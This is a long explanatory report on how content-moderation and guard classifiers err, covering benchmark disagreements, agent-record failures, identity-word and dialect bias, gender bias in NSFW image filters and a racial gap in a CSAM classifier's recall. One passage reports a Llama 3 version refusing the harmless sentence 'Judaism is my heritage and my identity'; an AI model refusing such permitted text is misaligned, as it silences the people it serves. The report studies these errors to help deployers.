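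ShieldGemma's results depend even more on the test. It misses most of the harms in BeaverTails. But *TRACE* (2026), which tests guard models on prompts, reasoning and replies from AI systems that reason at length, found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly block far more than they miss. A deployer needs to know which kind of error is more common to correct for it, and the published results disagree about that.

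Two teams can get different results for the same model on the same data. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.5 points and an F1 score of 0.79 for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation set. Lek and colleagues report 28.8 points and 0.66. Part of the difference may come from Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial". Lek and colleagues used the model's "strict" mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. Counting it as safe would give different numbers.

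Testers also have to decide how to score items for which a model gives no usable answer. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces another guard model, reports results for 35 models on 44 datasets and excludes such items. In the worst case, this removed 421 of 1,709 items, or 24.6%. Excluding them can raise a model's score but never lower it, compared with counting them as errors. A deployer can't exclude items, because its product must either show or block each one.

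Guard models also tend to do worse on newly written prompts than on published ones, which may have been in their training data. Majhi and colleagues found a similar drop in simple classifiers they had trained to recognise attacks from the words used. One had a recall of 95.5% when its training and test prompts came from the same nine collections, but only 27.0% when it was trained on four collections and tested on the other five. The classifiers also gave confident scores to attacks they missed. In a system that sent only uncertain cases to a stronger model, 72.2% of the attacks from unfamiliar collections never reached that model. A deployer that has people review only borderline scores would miss such attacks in the same way.

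### From chats to agent records

Content can change format as well as subject. Image classifiers may have to judge generated pictures instead of photographs. A guard model's input changes when a company turns its chatbot into an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a database. The guard model then has to judge a long record of instructions, tool calls and results, where the harm may be in a single step.

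Pham and colleagues tested safety classifiers on ATBench, a set of agent records. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 score of 0.07, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard had 0.10 and 0.08. The smaller Qwen3Guard had scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on four sets of ordinary prompts. Its confidence was also poorly calibrated on the agent records, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 49 points. Specialised models also did poorly outside their speciality. PolicyGuard-4B, which is built to detect violations of a stated policy, scored 0.88 on a benchmark of policy violations but 0.07 on ATBench.

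The team then took 1,000 public safety cases and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, agent records and records of several agents working together. They retrained the smaller Qwen3Guard on the rewritten cases and called the new model UniGuard. Retraining raised the F1 score on ATBench from 0.10 to 0.66 and barely changed the scores on ordinary chats. This suggests that the unfamiliar format caused much of the original failure, although the new training data also included kinds of harm specific to agents. A deployer that gives its chatbot tools should test its existing guard model on agent records before relying on it.

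Smaller changes in context can also change a classifier's verdict. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe replies and paired each with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one. The guard models were supposed to judge only the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for prompts and replies, showed no change. The more sensitive models could block a chatbot's polite refusal of a dangerous request.

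### What a buyer can still learn from benchmarks

Benchmarks are more useful for ruling a classifier out than for choosing one. If a classifier does badly on clear examples of a category the deployer cares about, and the tester gave it the right policy, it is unlikely to do better on messier real content. A good result is only a reason to test the classifier further.

Comparisons within one benchmark are safer than comparisons between benchmarks, because the models are tested on the same items. The buyer should still check who ran the test. Lek and colleagues, Pham and colleagues and IBM all tested their own models, and Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) present both a benchmark and their own moderation model in *GuardEval*. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a separate comparison of guard models, but its page is headed "In partnership with NVIDIA", and NVIDIA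 also publishes guard models.

The most useful numbers to look for are recall and the false-positive rate, preferably for each category. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports both alongside F1, so a buyer can put them into the precision formula with an estimate of its own prevalence. If a supplier gives precision and recall instead, the buyer can work out the false-positive rate, provided it knows the prevalence in the test:

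*f* = *r* × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

IBM's comparison lists a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 53.3% for the original Llama Guard. If half the test items were unsafe, the false-positive rate was about 8.6%. At that rate, in traffic where one item in 1,000 is unsafe, only about one flag in 160 would be correct, and the model would still miss almost half of the unsafe items.

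## Whose text is wrongly blocked or wrongly passed?

A classifier can block harmless text about a group of people and also miss attacks on the same group. This happens when it relies too heavily on identity words, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Here are three invented sentences and the scores an invented classifier might give them, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Sentence | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
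| "My brother is straight and teaches maths." | 0.30 | Passed |
| "My brother is gay and teaches maths." | 0.54 | Blocked |
| "People like your brother shouldn't be allowed near a school." | 0.35 | Passed |

The first two sentences differ in one word and are equally harmless, so the gap of 0.24 must come from that word. The third sentence is the only hostile one, but it contains no identity word and no slur. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to catch the third sentence also blocks the second.

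Classifiers probably learn this from their training data, since much online text that names minorities is abusive. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined HateXplain, a public collection of labelled posts. Of the sentences that referred to a minority by a neutral name, annotators had labelled 85% as hate speech. A classifier trained on those sentences could be right 85% of the time by flagging all of them, without learning what makes a sentence hateful.

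### Harmless mentions and coded attacks

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each half hateful and half harmless. The hostility is mostly explicit in one dataset, Civil Comments, and mostly implied through stereotypes and jokes in another, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC).

| Service | False-positive rate, Civil Comments | Miss rate, Civil Comments | False-positive rate, SBIC | Miss rate, SBIC |
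|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five services missed more of the implied hate. Amazon and Perspective did well on Civil Comments, but they may have had an advantage. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, also published that dataset, and Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer's earlier workshop paper, *Watching the Watchers*, suggests that Amazon may have trained its service on it. Jigsaw reports that Perspective scores 0.97 to 0.99 on a measure of how well it ranks hateful text above harmless text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the audit, Perspective scored 0.97 on Civil Comments but only 0.70 to 0.83 on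 the other three datasets.

The services tended to over-block text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed implied hate, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. In the most extreme result, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people from ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written sentences. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged sentences were harmless.

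Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the identity words themselves were responsible by building about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named. Most minority group names raised the score compared with the majority group name. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people and appeared in every service. For the "gay" subgroup, the average gap was 0.24, the same as in the invented example.

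Names for Latino people usually lowered the score slightly, and the services also often missed attacks on Latino people. The team suggests that the training data contained too few such attacks. If so, a classifier can harm a group by associating its name with hate too weakly as well as too strongly.

The team then masked words and rescored the text to estimate how much each word contributed to the wrong verdicts. "Gay", "muslim" and "christians" were among the largest contributors to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, while "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences pass. Two researchers also read about 2,000 errors. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. The researchers judged that another 10% of OpenAI's "false positives" were hateful, so some of the measured error comes from bad labels in the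 datasets.

Rude words have a similar effect to identity words. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) asked a language model to rewrite comments and compared the verdicts before and after. In one case, a question about the Chinese selling "crap" to Walmart became one about "low-quality products", and all four services they tested changed their verdict from unsafe to safe. After the rewrite, OpenAI's service flagged only 35% of the political Reddit comments it had flagged before. The rewrite did make some comments harmless, but only 16 of the 100 harmful Reddit comments that the researchers checked by hand. Hostile comments are therefore much more likely to get through if they are worded politely.

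Newer systems show signs of the same problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts of three guard models, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, correlate with a simple blocklist. Some correlation is natural, since hateful text contains more slurs. But blocklists of this kind also remove harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. Chatbots can make both errors too. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a version of Meta's Llama 3 refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", and models often resisted attacks on disabled people less than attacks on prominent racial and religious groups.

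### Films, television and fiction

A company that uses AI to write stories has different moderation concerns from one that runs a comment section. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems: Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. It used about 544,000 short online texts and 24,000 texts closer to what people use generative AI for, including summaries of films and television episodes. The study treated a film summary as acceptable if the film was suitable for 13-year-olds.

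They define speech suppression for a group *i* as:

speech suppression<sub>i</sub> = false-positive rate for text related to group *i* ÷ false-positive rate for the whole dataset

A value of 1 means the classifier wrongly flags text about the group as often as text in general, and a value of 2 means twice as often. For systems that return scores instead of flags, the team used the median score of acceptable texts in place of the false-positive rate.

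The highest ratio for OpenAI's flags on the creative and AI-related texts was 5.05, for text about men. On the short online texts, it was 2.19, for text about non-Christian religions. The lower ratio goes with the higher false-positive rate, because OpenAI's overall rate was about 3% on the creative and AI-related texts and 20% on the short ones. Multiplying each ratio by the overall rate gives a false-positive rate of about 15% for text about men and 44% for text about non-Christian religions. A deployer should therefore ask for the underlying rates as well as the ratio.

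Violence probably explains much of the result for men. In a sample of 50 creative and AI-related texts that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged, 29 involved violence, often from the plot of a film or television episode. When the team tested short template sentences in which only the identity word changed, OpenAI's service had a speech suppression value of 0 for men, so words for men don't seem to be the cause. Retraining the classifier on identity words therefore wouldn't help a scriptwriter whose thriller is wrongly blocked.

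For other groups, the systems often wrongly flagged text under a category that matched a stereotype. They tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about gay or straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. A deployer that can see separate category scores can look for these combinations of group and category in its own logs.

### Why the audits disagree about the best service

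Achara and Chhabra compared OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai, a company that sells AI models. They mainly used online comments that annotators had labelled by the group mentioned. One of their measures was demographic parity, which compares how often a classifier flags text about two groups:

demographic parity difference = |share flagged for group A − share flagged for group B|

OpenAI's service had the largest differences, including 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation and 7.4 for gender. Google's had almost none. Hartmann and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with Google's service performing worst overall and OpenAI's seeming the least biased in the sentence pairs. Perspective's results also differ between audits.

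| Service | A good result | A bad result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nearly equal flag rates across groups (Achara and Chhabra) | Flags 58% of harmless text in Civil Comments (Hartmann and colleagues) | It flags so much text about everyone that there is little room for a difference |
| OpenAI | Smallest gaps between paired sentences (Hartmann and colleagues) | Largest gaps in flag rates (Achara and Chhabra) | Paired sentences differ in one word; ordinary comments about two groups differ in many ways |
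| Perspective | Lowest worst-case speech suppression (Proebsting and colleagues) | Misses 75% of the hate in ToxiGen (Hartmann and colleagues) | Speech suppression doesn't count misses |

Fairness also depends on the threshold. Achara and Chhabra used 0.5 for the services that return scores. When they raised it to 0.7, the minimum Jigsaw recommends for Perspective, Perspective became fairer and Google's service became less fair.

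The date of testing is less likely to explain the disagreement about OpenAI. Achara and Chhabra tested an older text-only model, and Hartmann and colleagues finished their queries a month before OpenAI released its current model in September 2024, so neither audit shows how the current model performs.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, did test the current model. They combined 125 group names with stock phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, most of them hateful, and ran them through seven systems: Perspective, four general language models, and the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral. On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. For attacks on "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94.

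These gaps partly reflect different scales. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flags text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. An average score of 0.42 from OpenAI is therefore just above its own threshold. A deployer that set a threshold of 0.5 for both services would flag less text than OpenAI does by default and more than Mistral does.

Attacks based on sexual orientation got the highest average score across the seven systems, 0.82, compared with 0.58 for class and 0.56 for education. This is compatible with the finding that services under-protect LGBTQIA+ people, because every sentence in this test names its target, while the attacks that Hartmann and colleagues found hardest to detect often don't. A classifier that gives high scores to text containing the word "gay" will do well on this test but badly on attacks that don't name their target.

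The researchers also included positive sentences. Most systems gave the ones without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective gave them an average of about 0.1. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Some deployers would want to block praise for the Klan, so the gap may come from different rules rather than an error by either supplier.

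### Dialects, reclaimed words and other languages

In 2019, researchers found that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Newer systems still seem to have this problem. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes an audit from the same year in which several language models rated the same content as more toxic in African American English than in Standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that harmful-content detectors flag the dialect disproportionately even when the text doesn't mention race, so removing a classifier's reaction to words like "Black" would not be enough to protect people who write in it.

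Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted community use among themselves to express affection or pride, are even harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. None of the eight reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

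Chance and Chang tried to fix this by defining reclaimed slurs in the prompt, but the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Systems that don't take their policy from a prompt couldn't be steered this way.

The comparison between systems is less certain. Llama Guard doesn't label slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, so the researchers counted every "unsafe" label as meaning the slur was derogatory, even though the model could have flagged the post for something else. They also describe OpenAI's moderation model as giving written explanations, but OpenAI's documentation lists only flags, scores and input types.

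For languages other than English, the main difficulty is often that the classifier can't tell harmful text from harmless text at all. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent guard models, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at separating hateful sentences from harmless lookalikes.

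More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved. One system wrongly blocked and wrongly passed text most often in the same language.

Sabadin and colleagues also warn that if a supplier reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A classifier that detects almost nothing in Arabic will rarely flag any Arabic post, including harmless ones, so its false positive rate for Arabic will be low. Lowering the threshold for Arabic wouldn't solve this, because the classifier still couldn't distinguish abuse from ordinary conversation.

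### What suppliers have done about it

OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may be biased towards or against certain groups, and describes one attempt to reduce this bias. It filled in templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a real group, to make a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", to make a safe one. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier model's training data raised its average precision on hateful content, across all levels of recall, from 0.417 to 0.551.

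That is a large improvement in detecting hate, but it doesn't measure fairness because it doesn't compare groups. The published example could teach the model part of the wrong lesson, because it shows that "black" can be harmless when it describes a blanket but doesn't include a harmless sentence about Black people. OpenAI may have added such sentences elsewhere in the training data.

Proebsting and colleagues' template sentences provide an outside check on the template training. OpenAI's flags had a speech suppression value between 0 and 0.1 for seven of the nine groups, but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. The researchers conclude that the training worked for most groups but not for sexual orientation, although they had no version of the model without that training for comparison.

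OpenAI's scores varied more across groups than its flags did. For disability, the speech suppression value was 0 using flags but 1.80 using scores. Harmless sentences about disability scored higher than usual, but not high enough to cross OpenAI's threshold. A deployer that sets a lower threshold could wrongly flag these sentences more often than others.

Jigsaw has worked on the same problem for years and published some of the datasets researchers use to measure it. Proebsting and colleagues credit this work for Perspective's comparatively even results and take it as a sign that other suppliers could improve too. OpenAI reports that its current model is more accurate than the previous one across 40 languages, but its developer documentation doesn't give figures for each language. Google places the responsibility on deployers, warning them in its documentation not to depend on the scores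 for "reliability or accuracy".

### Equal error rates can still look unfair

One goal for a classifier is to have the same recall and false-positive rate for every group, which researchers call equality of odds. If one group receives more abuse than another, a classifier that meets this goal will fail two other reasonable tests of fairness.

Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on comments about each of two groups. A site has 1,000 comments about each group. Of these, 200 of the comments about group A and 20 of the comments about group B are hateful.

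| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments flagged | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
| Share of all comments flagged | 20% | 6.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 25% |

The classifier fails demographic parity because it flags comments about group A three times as often as comments about group B. Its precision is also unequal because three in four flags on comments about group B are wrong, compared with one in five for group A.

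This isn't a quirk of the chosen numbers. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, as in the precision formula:

share flagged = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + *p*(*r* − *f*)

If *r* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the shares can be equal only if *r* = *f*. The classifier would then flag harmless comments as often as hateful ones, which makes it useless. Achara and Chhabra used such a classifier, which flags comments at random, as their example of perfect fairness. Precision also differs between the groups unless the classifier has no false positives or catches no hateful comments.

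A gap in flag rates between groups does not by itself show that a classifier is biased, because the text about one group may contain more abuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* similarly warns against comparing chatbots' raw refusal rates when the proportion of toxic prompts differs between groups. To check for bias, a deployer needs the false-positive and miss rates for each group, and enough labelled text about each group to estimate them.

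The kind of equality that matters most depends on what happens after a flag. If the product blocks text automatically, the false-positive rate determines how often it blocks harmless text about a group. If human reviewers check every flag, unequal precision becomes a bigger concern. Reviewers who find that three-quarters of the flags about group B are wrong may start to dismiss them all, including the 16 that are right.

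## Which people do image classifiers misjudge?

An image classifier's two kinds of error harm different people. A photo app that wrongly blocks a holiday picture harms the person who posted it, who at least knows that something happened, while one that lets through a picture of child sexual abuse harms the child in it, who may never have heard of the app. In the tests published so far, general NSFW classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and the one CSAM classifier with public results by race missed the most abuse in images of Black children.

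### Safe pictures of women

Leu and colleagues ran three NSFW classifiers on photographs from two public collections. Google Conceptual Captions contains captioned pictures that software gathered from the web, and Microsoft's MSCOCO contains everyday scenes for training object recognition. Other researchers had already labelled the apparent gender of people in many of these pictures. The team kept the pictures in which everyone pictured had the same label, 11,106 from Google's set and 11,628 from Microsoft's. It treated them all as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. It also ran the classifiers on 11,685 pictures without people.

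| Share of safe pictures flagged | No people | Women, Google | Men, Google | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 model | 0.09% | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| LAION's NSFW Detector | 0.01% | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 1.12% | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

(The paper prints 0.397% for the InceptionV3 model on pictures without people, but its count of 10 wrong flags works out at 0.09%.)

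LAION's detector has by far the largest gap between women and men. On Google's pictures, it wrongly flagged women about 28 times as often as men: roughly 750 of the 4,037 pictures of women, compared with fewer than 50 of the 7,069 pictures of men. Women accounted for more than nine-tenths of the mistakes, although they appeared in little more than a third of the pictures.

A deployer would not learn this from the detector's overall false-positive rate on the Google set, which was 7.5%. That figure is far too high for men and far too low for women. On pictures like Google's, the rate would be below 1% for an app for men's haircuts and above 18% for an app for women's haircuts. A test on pictures without people would be even more misleading. The detector flagged only one of those, so a supplier that tested it on landscapes and furniture could truthfully report almost no false positives.

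Differences in what women and men wear in the photographs may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Leu and colleagues suggest that Google's set, which has looser collection rules, contains more pictures that resemble NSFW content. If it has more swimwear and lingerie pictures of women than of men, even a classifier that ignored gender would flag more women. But the team found that most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera. The gap also remained on MSCOCO, where the detector flagged women about six times as often as men.

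The Stable Diffusion checker is a less clear case. Its gap on Google's pictures is too large to be chance with this many photographs, but on MSCOCO it flagged women, men and pictures without people at almost the same rate. Whether a deployer finds a bias may therefore depend on the kind of pictures they have.

False positives also matter when a developer uses a classifier to clean training data. Google's labelled pictures start with 1.75 pictures of men for each picture of women. Removing everything LAION's detector flagged would raise the ratio to about 2.13. Leu and colleagues warn that a model trained on unbalanced pictures can reproduce and even amplify the imbalance. The developer would probably not notice, because a cleaning tool is supposed to remove pictures and nobody has a reason to check the ones it removed.

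### Faces, sausages and doughnuts

The team made heat maps to find which parts of a picture contributed to a wrong flag. For LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker, it used RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of a picture and records how the score changes. If the score tends to fall when an area is hidden, the map marks that area as important.

For LAION's detector, the face was the important area in almost every picture, even when a lot of skin was showing. In a picture of a woman next to a man wearing much less, the map still centred on her face. The three classifiers flagged few men, and many of those had features that people associate with femininity. This suggests that LAION's detector uses a feminine face as a clue to sexual content. It could have learned this if most of the explicit pictures in its training data showed women, but LAION hasn't explained how it chose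 those pictures.

The InceptionV3 model's maps often highlighted hands, women's faces and people eating. The team couldn't tell whether the model associates open mouths with sex or reacts to close-ups of faces. The Stable Diffusion checker reacted less to faces and more to objects. It flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, and the map for the doughnuts highlighted the hole. The other two classifiers passed every picture that showed only food. The checker compares pictures with a hidden list of concepts, and the team suspects that some of those concepts have shapes similar to these foods.

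These maps are weaker evidence than the flag rates. The paper shows selected examples and doesn't count how often each pattern occurs. The maps also can't separate the effect of a face from the effects of accompanying features, such as make-up or pose.

Classifiers also wrongly flag nudity in art. Researchers who tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes found bias by gender and by artistic style, and concluded that the classifiers were especially limited when given only the picture. A method that combined images with text did better, probably because a painted nude and a pornographic drawing can show the same body, but a caption naming the painter and a museum would distinguish them. Most products send only the picture to the classifier. Artists who sell work through social media can lose income as well as visibility when their work is wrongly flagged.

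### Skin tone and age

Leu and colleagues also compared flag rates by skin tone and age. These are the results for Google's pictures:

| Share of safe pictures flagged | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Age 0–14 | Age 15–29 | Age 30–64 | Age 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 model | 0.73% | 0.10% | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
| LAION's NSFW Detector | 8.35% | 1.91% | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
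| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 5.19% | 1.62% | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often, including on MSCOCO, but the counts behind these rates are small. Google's set had 8,607 pictures of people with lighter skin and 1,048 of people with darker skin. The InceptionV3 model's 0.10% rate for darker skin is a single picture, so one more mistake would have doubled it. The team also reported each attribute separately. If women made up a larger share of the lighter-skinned people, some of the skin-tone gap would be due to gender.

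LAION's detector mostly flagged people aged 15 to 29, while the other two classifiers flagged children most often. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged about one in 11 safe pictures of children, and many of the wrongly flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. A family photo service that used the checker would therefore block some pictures that parents want to keep. Exposed skin probably contributes, but Leu and colleagues say they don't know why the rate is higher for children.

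Annotators guessed people's gender and skin tone, choosing from only two options for each. More seriously, the team did not measure how often the classifiers missed NSFW pictures, because it had no reliable labelled collection of them and had ethical objections to downloading and keeping such material. The low false-positive rate for men may therefore mean that the classifiers judge pictures of men more accurately, or that they flag pictures of men less often in general, in which case they would also miss more explicit ones. The same uncertainty applies to people with darker skin.

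### Abuse images of Black children

The first public figures on which people are affected by a CSAM classifier's misses come from its supplier. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM image classifier, describing the model's training, performance and limits. ROOST calls it the first model card for a CSAM classifier. The card reports results by estimated age, race and sex, using restricted images from past cases.

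Rodriguez and colleagues drew attention to the classifier's results by race. Its main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

The difference is larger when expressed as misses. Out of 1,000 abuse images tagged as Black, the classifier would miss about 387, compared with between 97 and 155 out of 1,000 from another group. The miss rate for images tagged as Black is roughly 2.5 to 4 times as high.

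Chance is an unlikely explanation even if the group was small. If the true recall for images tagged as Black were 84.5%, the same as for the next-lowest group, a test with only 50 such images would give a result as low as 61.3% about once in 10,000 tries. This assumes that the images are independent, which may be wrong for police evidence. If the 50 images came from three cases, with the same few children in the same rooms, one difficult case could lower the whole figure. The number of cases in each group would therefore be as useful to a deployer as the number of images.

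According to ROOST, the classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The card also warns that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic because prevalence differs, as explained earlier.

Even so, this classifier checks images for sexual content involving minors, which OpenAI's general moderation endpoint does not. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists that category as text-only, so a deployer that uses only the endpoint will miss effectively all such images for every group.

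### Fewer flags for the same number of finds

OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

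These two statements describe the same result. If the old tool flagged 100 images and the new one flags 52, with the same number of abusive images in each set, precision rises by a factor of 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9. This doesn't show that the classifier finds more abuse. Reviewers benefit because they have to look at about half as many images, and so do users whose harmless images are no longer seen by a stranger.

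This kind of comparison also can't reveal images that both tools miss. If the old tool was also weaker on images of Black children, the new one could find as many images overall and still have that weakness. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a news summary, says that the images were uploads to ChatGPT and that results may differ on other services. A school messaging app or a dating site, for example, would have different users and pictures.

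Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reports one figure from each:

- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unseen CSAM.
- At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

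The figures can't be compared with each other. The figure from fal is precision, but only for the highest-scoring flags. The one from invideo AI depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit's is recall on drawings and animations, where the race of a real child is not a factor. None of them helps a deployer judge whether the racial gap would appear in its own traffic.

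### Credit for publishing, and nothing to compare with

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible, and say that it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They write that if the test set resembles real abuse images, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They expect other CSAM classifiers to have similar biases, since researchers have documented such differences in text and image moderation for years. Outsiders can't check this, because the other suppliers don't publish model cards.

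The reviewers have some ties to the launch. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which connected the classifier to Coop, its free moderation software. François and another reviewer, Margaret Mitchell, had also argued for model cards earlier in the year, in the article by François and colleagues. They had reasons to welcome the card, but their review centres on its most damaging number.

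ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which the difficulty of evaluation and the legal limits on handling this material discourage every supplier from publishing first. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies worry about criticism and even liability. A buyer can unintentionally make this worse, for example by rejecting OpenAI's classifier after reading about the 61.3% and paying for one with no published results by race. The buyer then has no way to know whether the new classifier is better or worse for Black children. To put some pressure on suppliers, Coop shows a model card for every third-party classifier that a deployer connects, even if all the fields are empty.

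Independent testing would help more. OpenAI calls for shared benchmarks in its card, and ROOST has started a research project on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that results could change with the data. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, probably perform quite differently.

### What might cause the gap

The most familiar explanation is that the training data contained too few images of Black children. If so, recall should be lowest for the groups with the fewest training images, and adding images of those groups should raise it. Suppliers can't collect these images themselves and depend on what child-protection organisations hold and are allowed to share.

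The groups' test images may also differ in ways that have little to do with race. The classifier is weaker on the youngest children, so a group with a larger share of them would have lower recall. As a hypothetical example, say it finds 50% of abuse images of the youngest children and 90% of the rest, whatever the child's race. Recall would then be 61.3% for one group and 84.5% for another if the youngest children made up about 72% of the first group and 14% of the second. With these numbers, the age difference would have to be very large, so age is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It could still explain part of it, as could blurred or badly lit pictures if they are more common in one group.

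A CSAM classifier has to use signs of age to distinguish abuse images from adult pornography. If it tends to judge Black children to be older than they are, it will pass some abuse images as pictures of adults. Software also has trouble recognising children in general. In one test on pictures that weren't limited to faces, the best of three methods found 75.3% of the pictures that contained children. OpenAI could check whether misjudged age explains the missed images by testing whether an ordinary pornography classifier gives them high scores.

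Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Children with the same skin tone can have different racial tags, and a single tag covers a wide range of skin tones. If the classifier's errors come from dark skin in dim light, grouping children by racial tag would obscure the effect, and the miss rate for the darkest-skinned children could be higher than 38.7%.

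The false-positive rate for each group would help narrow down the causes. If the classifier gave lower scores to all pictures of Black children, harmless and abusive alike, it would have fewer false positives for this group as well as more misses. Leu and colleagues found that all three of their classifiers flagged fewer safe pictures of people with darker skin, but those classifiers had a different task, and nobody measured their misses.

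If low scores are the problem, a lower threshold would recover many of the missed images. To lower it only for Black children, a deployer would need software to guess each child's race, which would make its own errors. The deployer could lower the threshold for everyone, but reviewers would then have to look at more harmless pictures. If the classifier is instead worse at telling abusive from harmless pictures when the children are Black, a lower threshold would mostly add false positives, and only a better classifier would close the gap.

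## Do image classifiers trained on photographs work on generated images?

In the main published comparison, from 2024, several popular classifiers were worse at recognising sexual content in generated images than in images from the web. A classifier trained on generated images did better on generated images than on web images. Both results are consistent with distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. But the results could also have other explanations, and newer tests suggest that a classifier's performance can vary greatly between image generators.

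In 2022, Stöckl tested a general-purpose object classifier on 8,610 pictures that Stable Diffusion had made from dictionary definitions. The classifier names the right object in 88.55% of photographs in a standard test, but it did so in only about 42% of the generated pictures. Stable Diffusion caused some of these errors because it was bad at drawing unusual animals, such as the black-footed ferret. If it drew some other animal instead, the classifier was right not to find a ferret. People have to label what each picture actually shows to separate the generator's errors from the classifier's.

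### What UnsafeBench measured

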